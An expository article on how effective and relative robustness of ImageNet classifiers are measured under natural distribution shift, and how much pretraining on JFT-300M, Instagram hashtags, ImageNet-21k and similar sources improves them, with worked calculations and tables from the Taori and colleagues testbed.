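# Pretraining on JFT, Instagram and ImageNet-21k as a source of robustness to natural distribution shift

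## What effective robustness measures

An image classifier is a model that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes. Researchers usually train one on a large set of labelled images and report its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right, on separate test images from the same source. For most of the 2010s the standard benchmark was ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. High ImageNet accuracy is useful mainly if the model also does well on photographs that somebody else collected, but models lose some accuracy on new photographs of the same classes. This loss is regular enough that a model's accuracy on the new photographs can be predicted quite closely from its ImageNet accuracy.

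A distribution shift is a change in the test data. It is natural when it comes from how people gathered unmodified images, and synthetic when somebody edits the pixels, for instance by adding noise or artificial fog. A few models do better under natural shift than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. Until OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, the main high-accuracy examples were models trained on datasets far larger than ImageNet, such as Google's JFT-300M or a billion Instagram photographs. CLIP learned from images paired with text. The earlier models' advantage on the best-known new test set was one or two percentage points, which is small enough that the way one measures it matters a good deal.

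### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to make a new ImageNet test set by repeating the steps used to make the original. They searched Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, and kept to images from a similar period. At least ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw each candidate image in a grid of 48 and marked the images that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. The researchers included original test images in the same grids to measure their selection frequencies, then drew ten new images per class with a similar spread of frequencies. After a manual check for wrong labels, they had 10,000 images, which they named ImageNetV2.

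ImageNet models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points from the original validation set to ImageNetV2. The most accurate model tested, PNASNet, dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The models' ranking hardly changed.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval on a score is at most about one point either way. Each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.11 extra points on ImageNetV2, so models that scored higher on ImageNet tended to drop less. This is evidence against overfitting from years of tuning on the same test images, which one would expect to produce the largest drops in the newest models. Recht and colleagues concede that there could still be a kind of overfitting that adds the same amount to every model's drop. Their preferred explanation is that the new images are slightly harder for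 the models.

ImageNetV2 now usually refers to one of three test sets drawn from the same pool of candidate images. That set matches the selection frequencies of the original test set, and average accuracy on it is 11.8 points lower than on the original. The second set requires a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and accuracy drops by 3.2 points. The third uses the ten most frequently selected images per class, and accuracy rises by 2.1 points. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, so the size of the drop depends a lot on a curation decision that few users of the benchmark would notice. It would be a mistake to expect a twelve-point drop on new data in general.

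The pattern in the models' scores is more consistent than the size of the drop. On all three versions, the scores lie close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues later fitted such a line to 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They got an R² of 0.996, so the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation on the scale they used. This line, or the curve it becomes on an ordinary percentage scale, is called the accuracy trend.

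### The other shifted test sets

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the commonly used distribution shifts, in the sense that its creators tried to avoid any shift. Four others appear frequently in this literature.

ObjectNet shows objects in a wide variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. One reanalysis found problems with ObjectNet's labels, but also found that a substantial accuracy drop remains after accounting for them. ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes and contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, selected from labelled photographs on Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites.

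When a shifted test set has fewer classes than ImageNet, the fair comparison is with ImageNet accuracy on the same classes. Otherwise part of the apparent loss or gain would come from those classes being easier or harder than the full ImageNet set.

### Effective robustness and relative robustness

Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, and its 10-point lead on ImageNet shrinks to 1 point. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use this pair in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to argue that accuracy under shift confounds a model's robustness with its general accuracy. Much earlier work had reported a higher score on a shifted test set as a gain in robustness when the model had simply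 become more accurate everywhere.

Their remedy is to compare each model with what the accuracy trend predicts for it. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of a model $f$ on the original test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model that scores $x$ on the original. Effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

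A model on the trend has $\rho = 0$, and a model two points above it has $\rho = 2$. The size of the drop alone would be a worse measure, because the drop shrinks as ImageNet accuracy rises, even for models on the trend. On ImageNetV2, the expected drop is about 12 points for a model with 76% ImageNet accuracy and about 8.5 points for a model with 88%.

A method can raise $\rho$ and still be useless, so Taori and colleagues add a second quantity. If $f'$ is what results from applying some method to a model $f$, its relative robustness is

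$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

the plain change in accuracy on the shifted images. A method worth using should make both numbers positive.

### How to build the prediction

Everything in $\rho$ hangs on $\beta$, which Taori and colleagues construct separately for each shifted test set:

1. Take standard models only, meaning models that trained on nothing but the 1,000-class ImageNet training set and whose makers used no method aimed at robustness.
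2. Convert each model's two accuracies, as fractions $a$, to the logit scale: $\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.
3. Fit a straight line to the converted pairs, with the original test set on the horizontal axis and the shifted one on the vertical.
4. To predict for a new model, convert its original accuracy, read off the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

The second step uses logits because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. Recht and colleagues' line in raw percentages (multiply by 1.11, subtract 20.2) gives a negative accuracy for any model below about 18% on ImageNet. The logit stretches the scale near its ends, where each percentage point is harder to gain. Going from 50% to 51% raises the logit by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, raises it by 0.70.

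The stretched scale also fits the data better. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) compared scales on the ImageNetV2 results of Recht and colleagues. R² was 0.984 for raw percentages, 0.995 for the probit (a similar transformation that uses the normal distribution) and 0.996 for the logit. The choice between logit and probit hardly matters, but using raw percentages instead makes a difference, most clearly at low accuracies. The last two columns below show what the two published lines predict for four models from their ImageNet accuracies, using the raw line and a logit line with slope 0.9225 and intercept −0.4896.

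| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, measured | Raw line (Recht and colleagues) | Logit line (Andreassen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Fisher vectors (a method that predates deep networks) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 25.8 |

Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a toy model, with the warning that nobody should take it for the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty $d$ and every classifier a skill $s$, and let the chance of a right answer be $\Phi(s-d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's average accuracy works out as

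$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit inverts $\Phi$, so probit-transformed accuracy on each test set is a linear function of skill. Transformed accuracy on the new test set is therefore a linear function of transformed accuracy on the original, with slope $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}\,/\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}$ and intercept $(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}$. The logit is similar enough in shape to the probit that the slope and intercept of a logit fit can be interpreted in the same way. A negative intercept means that the new images are harder on average, and a slope below 1 means that their difficulty varies more.

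The toy model assumes that a single number describes each classifier and that the same images are hard for all classifiers. If this is roughly right, more skill alone will not move a model off the line. A model with positive $\rho$ must then differ from the others in *which* images are hard for it, which makes such models interesting even when the gain is small.

Some shifts have no usable trend. Miller and colleagues trained many networks to recognise tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. With that much scatter, a network's distance from a fitted line would mean very little. The problem is milder on ImageNet-A. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to filter its images score close to chance (0.5%,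 with 200 classes), while for stronger models each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The trend therefore bends sharply at that ResNet-50's accuracy, and Taori and colleagues fit it in two pieces.

### Two worked examples

EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student is a Google network that learned partly from the JFT images. It scores 88.32% on ImageNet. With the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues, the prediction for ImageNetV2 goes as follows:

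$$\mathrm{logit}(0.8832) = \ln\frac{0.8832}{0.1168} \approx 2.023$$

$$0.9225 \times 2.023 - 0.4896 \approx 1.377$$

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.377}} \approx 0.798$$

A standard model with this accuracy should score about 79.8%. Taori and colleagues report a drop of 7.5 points for the network, so it scored about 80.8% and $\rho$ is about 1 point. They give 1.11 because they fitted their line to a different set of standard models. At this accuracy, their line predicts a drop of 8.6 points, or a score of about 79.7%. The choice of fitted line therefore changes $\rho$ by about a tenth of a point.

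The choice of scale changes effective robustness far more. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to raw percentages, using models with accuracies no higher than 83%. That line would predict 77.8% here and triple the network's effective robustness to 3 points. Values of $\rho$ from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same transformation to fit their lines.

Standard models also deviate from zero. In the full results from Taori and colleagues, those above 76% on ImageNet have a $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 between −0.87 (a wide ResNet-101) and +0.50 (Inception-v4). The plain ResNet-50, which many papers use as their baseline, has a $\rho$ of −0.77. A value of 1.11 is outside that range, but not by much. A model with positive $\rho$ can still lose most of the accuracy that the trend predicts it will lose. The Noisy Student network, for example, loses 7.5 of the predicted 8.6 points.

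The second example, which is invented, shows what $\tau$ is for. A model scores 76% on ImageNet and 64% on ImageNetV2, which puts it on the logit line. After retraining with a new method, it scores 66% and 56%. The line predicts 53.1% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 66% on ImageNet, so the retrained model has an effective robustness of 2.9 points, well above anything ordinary models achieve in the band just described. But its accuracy on the shifted images fell from 64% to 56%, so $\tau$ is −8. Someone who cares about accuracy on new photographs would choose the original model. Taori and colleagues found real networks with positive effective robustness and negative $\tau$ when they tested on video frames.

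The reverse is more common. Replacing the 76% model with a larger ordinary one at 82.9% raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 by about eight points but leaves $\rho$ near zero. The larger model is the better choice because it is more accurate on the new photographs, but it is no less sensitive to the change of test set than expected from its accuracy on the original one.

### The testbed of Taori and colleagues

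Most of the evidence on which kinds of model have positive $\rho$ comes from a comparison by Taori and colleagues. They tested 204 ImageNet models, most of them already trained and publicly available, under 213 conditions, for about a billion predictions in all. They put the scale at a hundred times that of earlier studies. Most of the conditions are synthetic: 38 types of image corruption, each at several severities, along with adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors) and a version of ImageNet in altered artistic styles. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. On the video sets, they measured both ordinary accuracy on single frames and whether a model keeps giving the right answer across nearly identical neighbouring frames. They treat ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in an appendix.

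The models fall into three groups. The first consists of standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, which define the trend. The second has 86 models with an intervention meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a change of architecture. The third has 30 models trained on substantially more data than the usual ImageNet set, including JFT, Instagram and the full ImageNet with its 21,841 classes. The paper's main text gives 78 standard models, for a total of 194, but the model-by-model list in its appendix marks 88 as standard, for a total of 204.

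Separating standard models from robustness interventions took some judgement. EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, a method that searches for good image distortions to train on, count as standard, whereas a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, counts as a robustness intervention. A different sorting would shift the baseline a little. The shift would probably be small on ImageNetV2, because the line there is fitted to dozens of standard models and fits them closely ($r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, against 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for single frames from YTBB-Robust).

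A more serious limit is that nobody designed these 204 models as an experiment. A network trained on Instagram photographs may differ from a standard one in size, architecture and training recipe as well as in data, and $\rho$ corrects only for the effect of those differences on ImageNet accuracy. Relative robustness is even harder to measure from such a collection because it requires the same model with and without the method. For that comparison, Taori and colleagues use variants of a single architecture, ResNet-50, which share the same starting point. It is also unclear whether $\mathrm{acc}_1$, the accuracy on ImageNet, is still the right reference for a model that learned mostly from other images.

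## The pretraining datasets and how models learned from them

The models that Taori and colleagues class as trained on more data used several very different datasets. The most important are Google's JFT-300M, a set of hashtagged Instagram photographs, and the full ImageNet, which most papers call ImageNet-21k. Nearly every model first learned from a large dataset (pretraining) and then trained further on the 1,000-class ImageNet set (fine-tuning) so that it would predict those 1,000 classes.

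### JFT-300M

JFT-300M has 300 million web images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) traces the dataset to the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm, rather than people, labelled the images by combining signals from web pages, links between pages and user feedback. It started from over a billion image-label pairs and kept those most likely to be right. About 20% of the remaining labels are wrong. For example, the algorithm confuses tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Sun and colleagues could not estimate how many correct labels are missing. The categories are also very uneven in size, with more than two million images of flowers but 131 of train conductors, and about 2,000 categories have fewer than 20 images.

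A collection of this size is bound to overlap with the test images. Sun and colleagues found near-duplicates in JFT for 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 11%, while ImageNet's own training set has near-duplicates of 890. Their JFT-pretrained network scored 79.2% on the full validation set and 79.3% without the duplicated images, so memorised copies do not explain its score. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, counted 6,470 near-duplicates. Before training their main model, they searched JFT for near-duplicates of their test images and removed all they found, fewer than 50,000 images.

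These counts concern the original ImageNet images, and ImageNetV2 did not yet exist when Sun and colleagues made theirs. Copies of the original test images could only raise a model's ImageNet accuracy, which would also raise the accuracy that the trend predicts on new images. They would therefore tend to lower effective robustness, $\rho$, whereas copies of the new test images would raise $\rho$. Outsiders cannot check for either kind of copy because JFT is internal to Google.

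### The Instagram photographs

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, used up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images, with users' hashtags as labels. They chose a list of hashtags, downloaded images carrying at least one of them, and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. One list had about 17,000 hashtags that match nouns in WordNet. Another had about 1,500 that match the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it yielded 940 million images. The images in this smaller set were included because users had tagged them with the names of ImageNet classes, so they are not a random sample of Instagram.

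This is weak supervision, since nobody checked the labels. Users attach hashtags to make their images easy to find, so many hashtags do describe the content. Others don't, such as #repost (an example from *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022)), and users leave out many that would fit. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) lists the amount of label noise as unknown. Mahajan and colleagues did not measure it either, but they tested the effect of adding more. Replacing 10% of the hashtags at random lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. This suggests that random errors do little harm, but users' mistakes are probably not random, and the experiment did not test mistakes that many users share.

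Mahajan and colleagues searched all 3.5 billion images for copies of test images, checked the candidates by eye and found duplicates of 150 ImageNet validation images, or 0.30%. They left these in and reported how far accuracy would fall if every one of them counted as an error: from 84.2% to 83.9% for one of their networks. The overlap looks far smaller than JFT's, although the search methods differed. (They put JFT's overlap at 1.78%, but that is 890 out of 50,000, the figure Sun and colleagues give for ImageNet's own training set.)

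Independent replication with the Instagram data is not possible because nobody outside the company can find out exactly which images the researchers used or download them in bulk. People can still browse Instagram by hashtag to get an impression of the data.

### ImageNet-21k and the smaller sources

ImageNet-21k, the third large source, is public. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) describes it as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. The standard 1,000-class ImageNet is a subset of it, so fine-tuning on ImageNet after pretraining on ImageNet-21k adds no new images.

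The classes in ImageNet-21k come from WordNet, and each image has one label, but some labels are more specific than others. One photograph of a cow may be labeled "cow" and another "animal", so a network that predicts "cow" for both is marked wrong on the second. Class sizes range from fewer than ten images to thousands. Ridnik and colleagues removed the classes with fewer than 500 images, which eliminated almost half of the classes but only 13% of the images and left 11,221 classes. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that 3,834 ImageNet validation images had near-duplicates in ImageNet-21k. When those images were removed from the test, the accuracy of a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k rose from 84.5% to 85.3%. If the near-duplicates had inflated the model's accuracy, removing them would have lowered it.

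Three smaller sources also appear in the comparisons:

- **The 11,000-class ImageNet subset.** Taori and colleagues include a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 of the ImageNet-21k classes. The cleaned set of Ridnik and colleagues has a similar number of classes but came out a year after the testbed.
- **YFCC-100M.** This is a public collection of about 90 million Flickr images with users' tags. Sun and colleagues considered it less varied than JFT because all of it comes from one site. Flickr is also where Recht and colleagues collected ImageNetV2.
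- **Tencent ML-Images.** Taori and colleagues describe this source only as a subset of OpenImages, another public collection.

### Pretraining on the source's own labels

The simplest way to use such a collection is to train a network to predict its labels. Sun and colleagues did this with ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer network. They gave it one output for each of the 18,291 JFT categories and used a hierarchy to fill in some missing labels, so that an image of an apple also counted as fruit. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet. They had planned about ten passes through the data but stopped after four, which took two months on 50 graphics processors. They say their results understate how much the data can help. This is the JFT model that shows no gain in effective robustness in the testbed, and insufficient training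 is one possible reason.

BiT, the recipe of Kolesnikov and colleagues, follows the same plan at a larger scale. Its default network is a ResNet-152 with every layer four times as wide as usual, for a total of 928 million parameters. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained three versions, BiT-S on standard ImageNet, BiT-M on ImageNet-21k and BiT-L on JFT. They replaced batch normalisation, a common way to keep a network's internal values stable, with two other methods that worked better for very large networks. After pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning adapts the network to each new task. On ImageNet, BiT-S scored 81.3%, BiT-M 85.4% and BiT-L 87.5%.

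To benefit from a larger pretraining dataset, a network also had to be larger and train for longer. An ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on JFT could do worse than one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. A network trained on ImageNet-21k for only the usual number of ImageNet steps also did worse than one trained on ImageNet itself.

Mahajan and colleagues trained ResNeXt-101 networks, a relative of ResNet, to predict hashtags. The models are called ResNeXt WSL, for weakly supervised learning. If an image had $k$ hashtags, the training target was $1/k$ for each. Some hashtags are far more common than others (#fineart is more than a million times as common as #shirtfront), so the researchers oversampled images with rare hashtags. They then replaced the output layer with a new one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned the whole network for 30 passes through ImageNet. The largest model reached 85.4%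 accuracy on ImageNet. Networks of this type trained only on ImageNet stopped improving at slightly under 80%, however large they were.

### Self-training

A network can also learn from images without using any labels that came with them. In self-training, a teacher model labels the images and a student model learns from the teacher's labels. The best-known case here is Noisy Student, which Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) presented in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. They took their images from JFT and ignored its labels:

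1. They trained a teacher, an EfficientNet-B7, on ImageNet in the ordinary way.
2. They removed the ImageNet validation images from JFT and let a small ImageNet model, EfficientNet-B0, assign each remaining image to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept an image only if the small model's confidence was above 0.3.
3. They took the 130,000 most confident images per class and repeated images at random in classes that had fewer. This gave 130 million training images, of which 81 million were distinct.
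4. The teacher labelled these images with a probability for every class. It saw them undistorted.
5. They trained a larger student, EfficientNet-L2, on ImageNet and the newly labelled images together, with 14 of the new images for each ImageNet image. They made the student's task harder with three kinds of noise: random distortions of the images, random removal of some of the network's units (dropout) and random skipping of whole layers (stochastic depth).
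6. The student became the teacher for another EfficientNet-L2, and they repeated this once more, with a ratio of 28 to 1 in the last round.

The noise is meant to stop the student from merely copying its teacher. The student has to make the same prediction for a distorted image that the teacher made for the clean one, so it learns to ignore the distortion. Because ImageNet images were part of the training throughout, the final network was fine-tuned separately for only 1.5 passes through ImageNet, at a higher resolution. It scored 88.4%, against 85.5% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone.

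Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues (2019), in *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification*, kept pretraining separate from fine-tuning. In their semi-supervised version (SSL), the teacher learned from ImageNet only. It then scored the YFCC-100M images, from which the researchers had removed the 5,000 closest matches to ImageNet validation images. For each ImageNet class, they selected the 16,000 highest-scoring images. They trained a student on this selection alone, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 student scored 75.9% before fine-tuning and 79.1% after, compared with 76.4% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

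The semi-weakly supervised version (SWSL) uses a better teacher, a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram hashtags and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The teacher selected 64,000 images per class from about a billion Instagram images, and the ResNet-50 student reached up to 81.2% accuracy. The hashtags affected the student only indirectly, through the teacher's training and the choice of images.

### Why finished models cannot isolate the effect of the data

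Common descriptions of a model, such as "trained on JFT" or "trained on a billion Instagram images", give only the data source and leave out the other details in the table.

| Model | Images besides standard ImageNet | Labels it learned from them | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 300 million, JFT | 18,291 categories, automatic | 79.2 |
| BiT-L | 300 million, JFT | 18,291 categories, automatic | 87.5 |
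| Noisy Student, EfficientNet-L2 | 81 million, JFT | 1,000 ImageNet classes, from a teacher | 88.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 WSL, largest | 940 million, Instagram | about 1,500 hashtags | 85.4 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | up to 64 million, Instagram | 1,000 ImageNet classes, from a teacher | 81.2 |
| SSL, ResNet-50 | up to 16 million, Flickr | 1,000 ImageNet classes, from a teacher | 79.1 |
| BiT-M | 14 million, ImageNet-21k | 21,841 WordNet classes | 85.4 |

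The three JFT models span nine points of ImageNet accuracy. BiT-L and the ResNet-101 learned from the same labels but differ in size, architecture and number of passes through the data (40 and 4, respectively). Noisy Student used less than a third of the images, favoured those that an ImageNet model already classified with confidence, and learned none of JFT's own categories. Its training also included heavy image distortion, which counts as a robustness method when used without extra data. The image counts in the literature need checking, because Xie and colleagues give 3.5 billion images for the largest WSL model, while Mahajan and colleagues report 940 million.

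A few experiments varied one factor at a time. Yalniz and colleagues picked 8,000 Instagram images per class either at random by hashtag or with the teacher, and trained the same ResNet-50 on each set before fine-tuning. It scored 76.8% with the random images and 79.2% with the teacher's, so selection alone added 2.4 points. Mahajan and colleagues found that pretraining on images with hashtags matched to ImageNet's classes gave better ImageNet accuracy than pretraining on twice as many images from a broader list of hashtags. Both experiments measured accuracy on ImageNet, however, and neither tested whether selection or labels affect the loss of accuracy on new photographs.

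BiT comes closest to a controlled comparison of sources, because the architecture stays the same. But going from BiT-S to BiT-L raises the number of images from 1.28 million to 300 million and the number of classes from 1,000 to 18,291. It also replaces one checked label per image with automatic labels, and photographs gathered for a benchmark with uncurated web images. The number of images processed in training, counting repeats, grows from about 115 million to about 12 billion. If BiT-L lies further above the accuracy trend than BiT-S, any of these changes could be the cause.

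## How large the gains were

The testbed has 30 models that used substantially more data than standard ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, 21 of them lie above the accuracy trend, one by 0.04 points, and nine lie below it. The median effective robustness, ρ, is +0.84 points. Taori and colleagues single out a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes (ρ = 2.1), several Instagram models (1.5), Noisy Student (1.1) and a ResNet-101 trained on JFT (−0.23) in their main text, and list the rest in their appendix.

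In the ResNeXt names below, a higher last number means a wider network, so 32x48d is the largest. BiT-M R50x3 is a ResNet-50 with layers three times as wide as usual. The two FixResNeXt models are versions of the largest hashtag-trained network, adjusted for higher-resolution test images. DPN stands for dual path network, another family of convolutional networks, and BN-Inception is an early Google network.

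| Extra data | Model | ImageNet (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | ResNet-18 SWSL | 73.29 | +1.74 |
| Instagram | ResNeXt-101 32x8d WSL | 82.69 | +1.59 |
| Instagram | ResNeXt-101 32x32d WSL | 85.09 | +1.54 |
| Instagram | ResNeXt-101 32x16d WSL | 84.18 | +1.51 |
| Instagram | ResNeXt-101 32x4d SWSL | 83.23 | +1.41 |
| Instagram | ResNet-50 SWSL | 81.18 | +1.35 |
| Instagram | ResNeXt-101 32x48d WSL | 85.44 | +1.26 |
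| Instagram | ResNeXt-50 32x4d SWSL | 82.18 | +1.26 |
| Instagram | ResNeXt-101 32x8d SWSL | 84.29 | +1.19 |
| Instagram | FixResNeXt-101 32x48d v2 | 86.36 | +0.97 |
| Instagram | FixResNeXt-101 32x48d | 86.26 | +0.95 |
| JFT-300M | EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student | 88.32 | +1.11 |
| JFT-300M | ResNet-101 | 79.20 | −0.23 |
| ImageNet, 11,000 classes | ResNet-152 | 76.18 | +2.09 |
| ImageNet-21k | BN-Inception | 65.24 | +1.78 |
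| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M R152x4 | 85.18 | −0.31 |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M R101x1 | 82.52 | −0.42 |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M R50x1 | 80.40 | −0.63 |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M R50x3 | 84.15 | −0.76 |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M R101x3 | 84.78 | −1.35 |
| ImageNet-21k, subset | DPN-92 | 79.4 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-21k, subset | DPN-68b | 77.0 | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-21k, subset | DPN-107 | 79.75 | −0.47 |
| YFCC-100M | ResNet-18 SSL | 72.60 | +1.24 |
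| YFCC-100M | ResNeXt-101 32x8d SSL | 81.63 | +0.73 |
| YFCC-100M | ResNet-50 SSL | 79.23 | +0.52 |
| YFCC-100M | ResNeXt-101 32x4d SSL | 80.93 | +0.48 |
| YFCC-100M | ResNeXt-50 32x4d SSL | 80.33 | +0.44 |
| YFCC-100M | ResNeXt-101 32x16d SSL | 81.84 | +0.30 |
| Tencent ML-Images | ResNet-101 | 78.25 | +0.04 |

Thirteen of the 30 models exceed one point, and nine of those used Instagram data. The other four are Noisy Student, the ResNet-152, BN-Inception and the ResNet-18 trained on Flickr images. The median of the 19 models that didn't use Instagram data is +0.04, which is practically on the trend. The claim that extra data brings one or two points therefore fairly describes only the Instagram models.

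The average is +1.34 for the eleven Instagram models, +0.62 for the six YFCC models and −0.69 for the five BiT-M models. The number of images does not explain this order. The JFT ResNet-101 was trained on 300 million images and lies below the trend, while the network with the highest value in the table was trained on part of ImageNet-21k. Differences in label quality and variety are one possible reason for the order.

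### The same architecture with and without extra data

The testbed also includes versions of several architectures trained only on standard ImageNet, which allows a closer comparison than averages over different networks. The values below are ρ on ImageNetV2.

| Architecture | ImageNet only | With Flickr images (SSL) | With Instagram images (SWSL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.46 | +1.24 | +1.74 |
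| ResNet-50 | −0.77 | +0.52 | +1.35 |
| ResNeXt-50 32x4d | +0.10 | +0.44 | +1.26 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x4d | −0.13 | +0.48 | +1.41 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | −0.34 | +0.73 | +1.19 |

The order is the same in all five rows. The average rise is 0.8 points with the Flickr images and 1.5 points with the Instagram images. The largest of these architectures also has a version pretrained directly on hashtags, which reaches +1.59, a rise of 1.9 points. This is probably the best evidence in the testbed that the data matter, because architecture cannot account for the difference.

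The comparison is still not a controlled experiment. The SWSL and SSL versions differ in their teachers and in the number of images selected, as well as in the source of the images. Other people trained the ImageNet-only networks with their own recipes, and the recipe can change ρ noticeably. The testbed has several ResNet-50s with ordinary supervised training on the full standard ImageNet set. The commonly used one has a ρ of −0.77, a version that Taori and colleagues trained themselves has −0.36, and a baseline from a paper on randomised smoothing (a defence against adversarial attacks) has +0.31. Measured against the highest of these three, the ResNet-50 gains 1.0 point from the Instagram data instead of 2.1.

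The other sources give mixed results in the same kind of comparison:

- **ResNet-101.** The ImageNet-only version is at +0.01. The JFT version is at −0.23 and the Tencent version at +0.04, so neither dataset helped.
- **ResNet-152.** Training on 11,000 ImageNet classes goes with a rise from +0.27 to +2.09, about as large as the rise from hashtags.
- **BN-Inception.** It already had +1.00 without extra data, so the +1.78 in the long table overstates what ImageNet-21k contributed. The rise is 0.78.

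The last two are the highest values of ρ in the whole group, and both come with lower accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet-152 falls from 78.3% to 76.2%, and BN-Inception falls from 73.5% to 65.2%. Whether such a model is any better on new photographs depends on relative robustness, τ, which one can split into two parts:

$$\tau(f') = \underbrace{\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))}_{\text{predicted from ImageNet accuracy}} + \underbrace{\rho(f') - \rho(f)}_{\text{change in effective robustness}}$$

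This follows from the definitions of ρ and τ. The approximate values below, in percentage points, use the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues for β.

| Change of training data | Predicted part | Change in ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, adding Instagram hashtags | +4.3 | +1.9 | +6.2 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 | −2.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| BN-Inception, ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet | −8.8 | +0.8 | −8.1 |

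The ResNet-152 with the best ρ of all 30 is no more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the ordinary ResNet-152, and BN-Inception is about eight points less accurate. The Instagram network improves a great deal, but the trend predicts about two thirds of that improvement for any model with the same gain on ImageNet. Someone who only wants a more accurate classifier would therefore have good reason to use the Instagram data even if ρ had stayed at zero.

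### How much of the loss remains

The trend found by Taori and colleagues predicts that Noisy Student will lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It loses 7.5, so the gain is 1.1 points, or about an eighth of the expected loss.

The same calculation, again using Andreassen and colleagues' line, gives similar shares for the other models. The Instagram models avoid between 10% and 16% of the predicted drop. The ResNet-152 avoids the largest share, 2.09 of about 12 points, or 17%. Every model in the testbed that used extra data avoids less than a fifth of the predicted drop.

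Among the networks pretrained on Instagram hashtags, the smallest has the highest ρ (+1.59) and the largest has the lowest (+1.26). This doesn't necessarily mean that bigger networks benefit less from the data, because more accurate models have a smaller predicted drop to begin with. As a share of that drop, the gain is 15% for the smallest network, 16% for the intermediate 32x32d network, and 13% for the largest.

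The gains were small relative to the amount of extra data. The largest hashtag-trained network was trained on more than 700 times as many images as the standard ImageNet training set contains. Taori and colleagues conclude that even training on 1,000 times more data is "far from closing the accuracy gaps", and that robustness to real data will probably require new algorithmic ideas.

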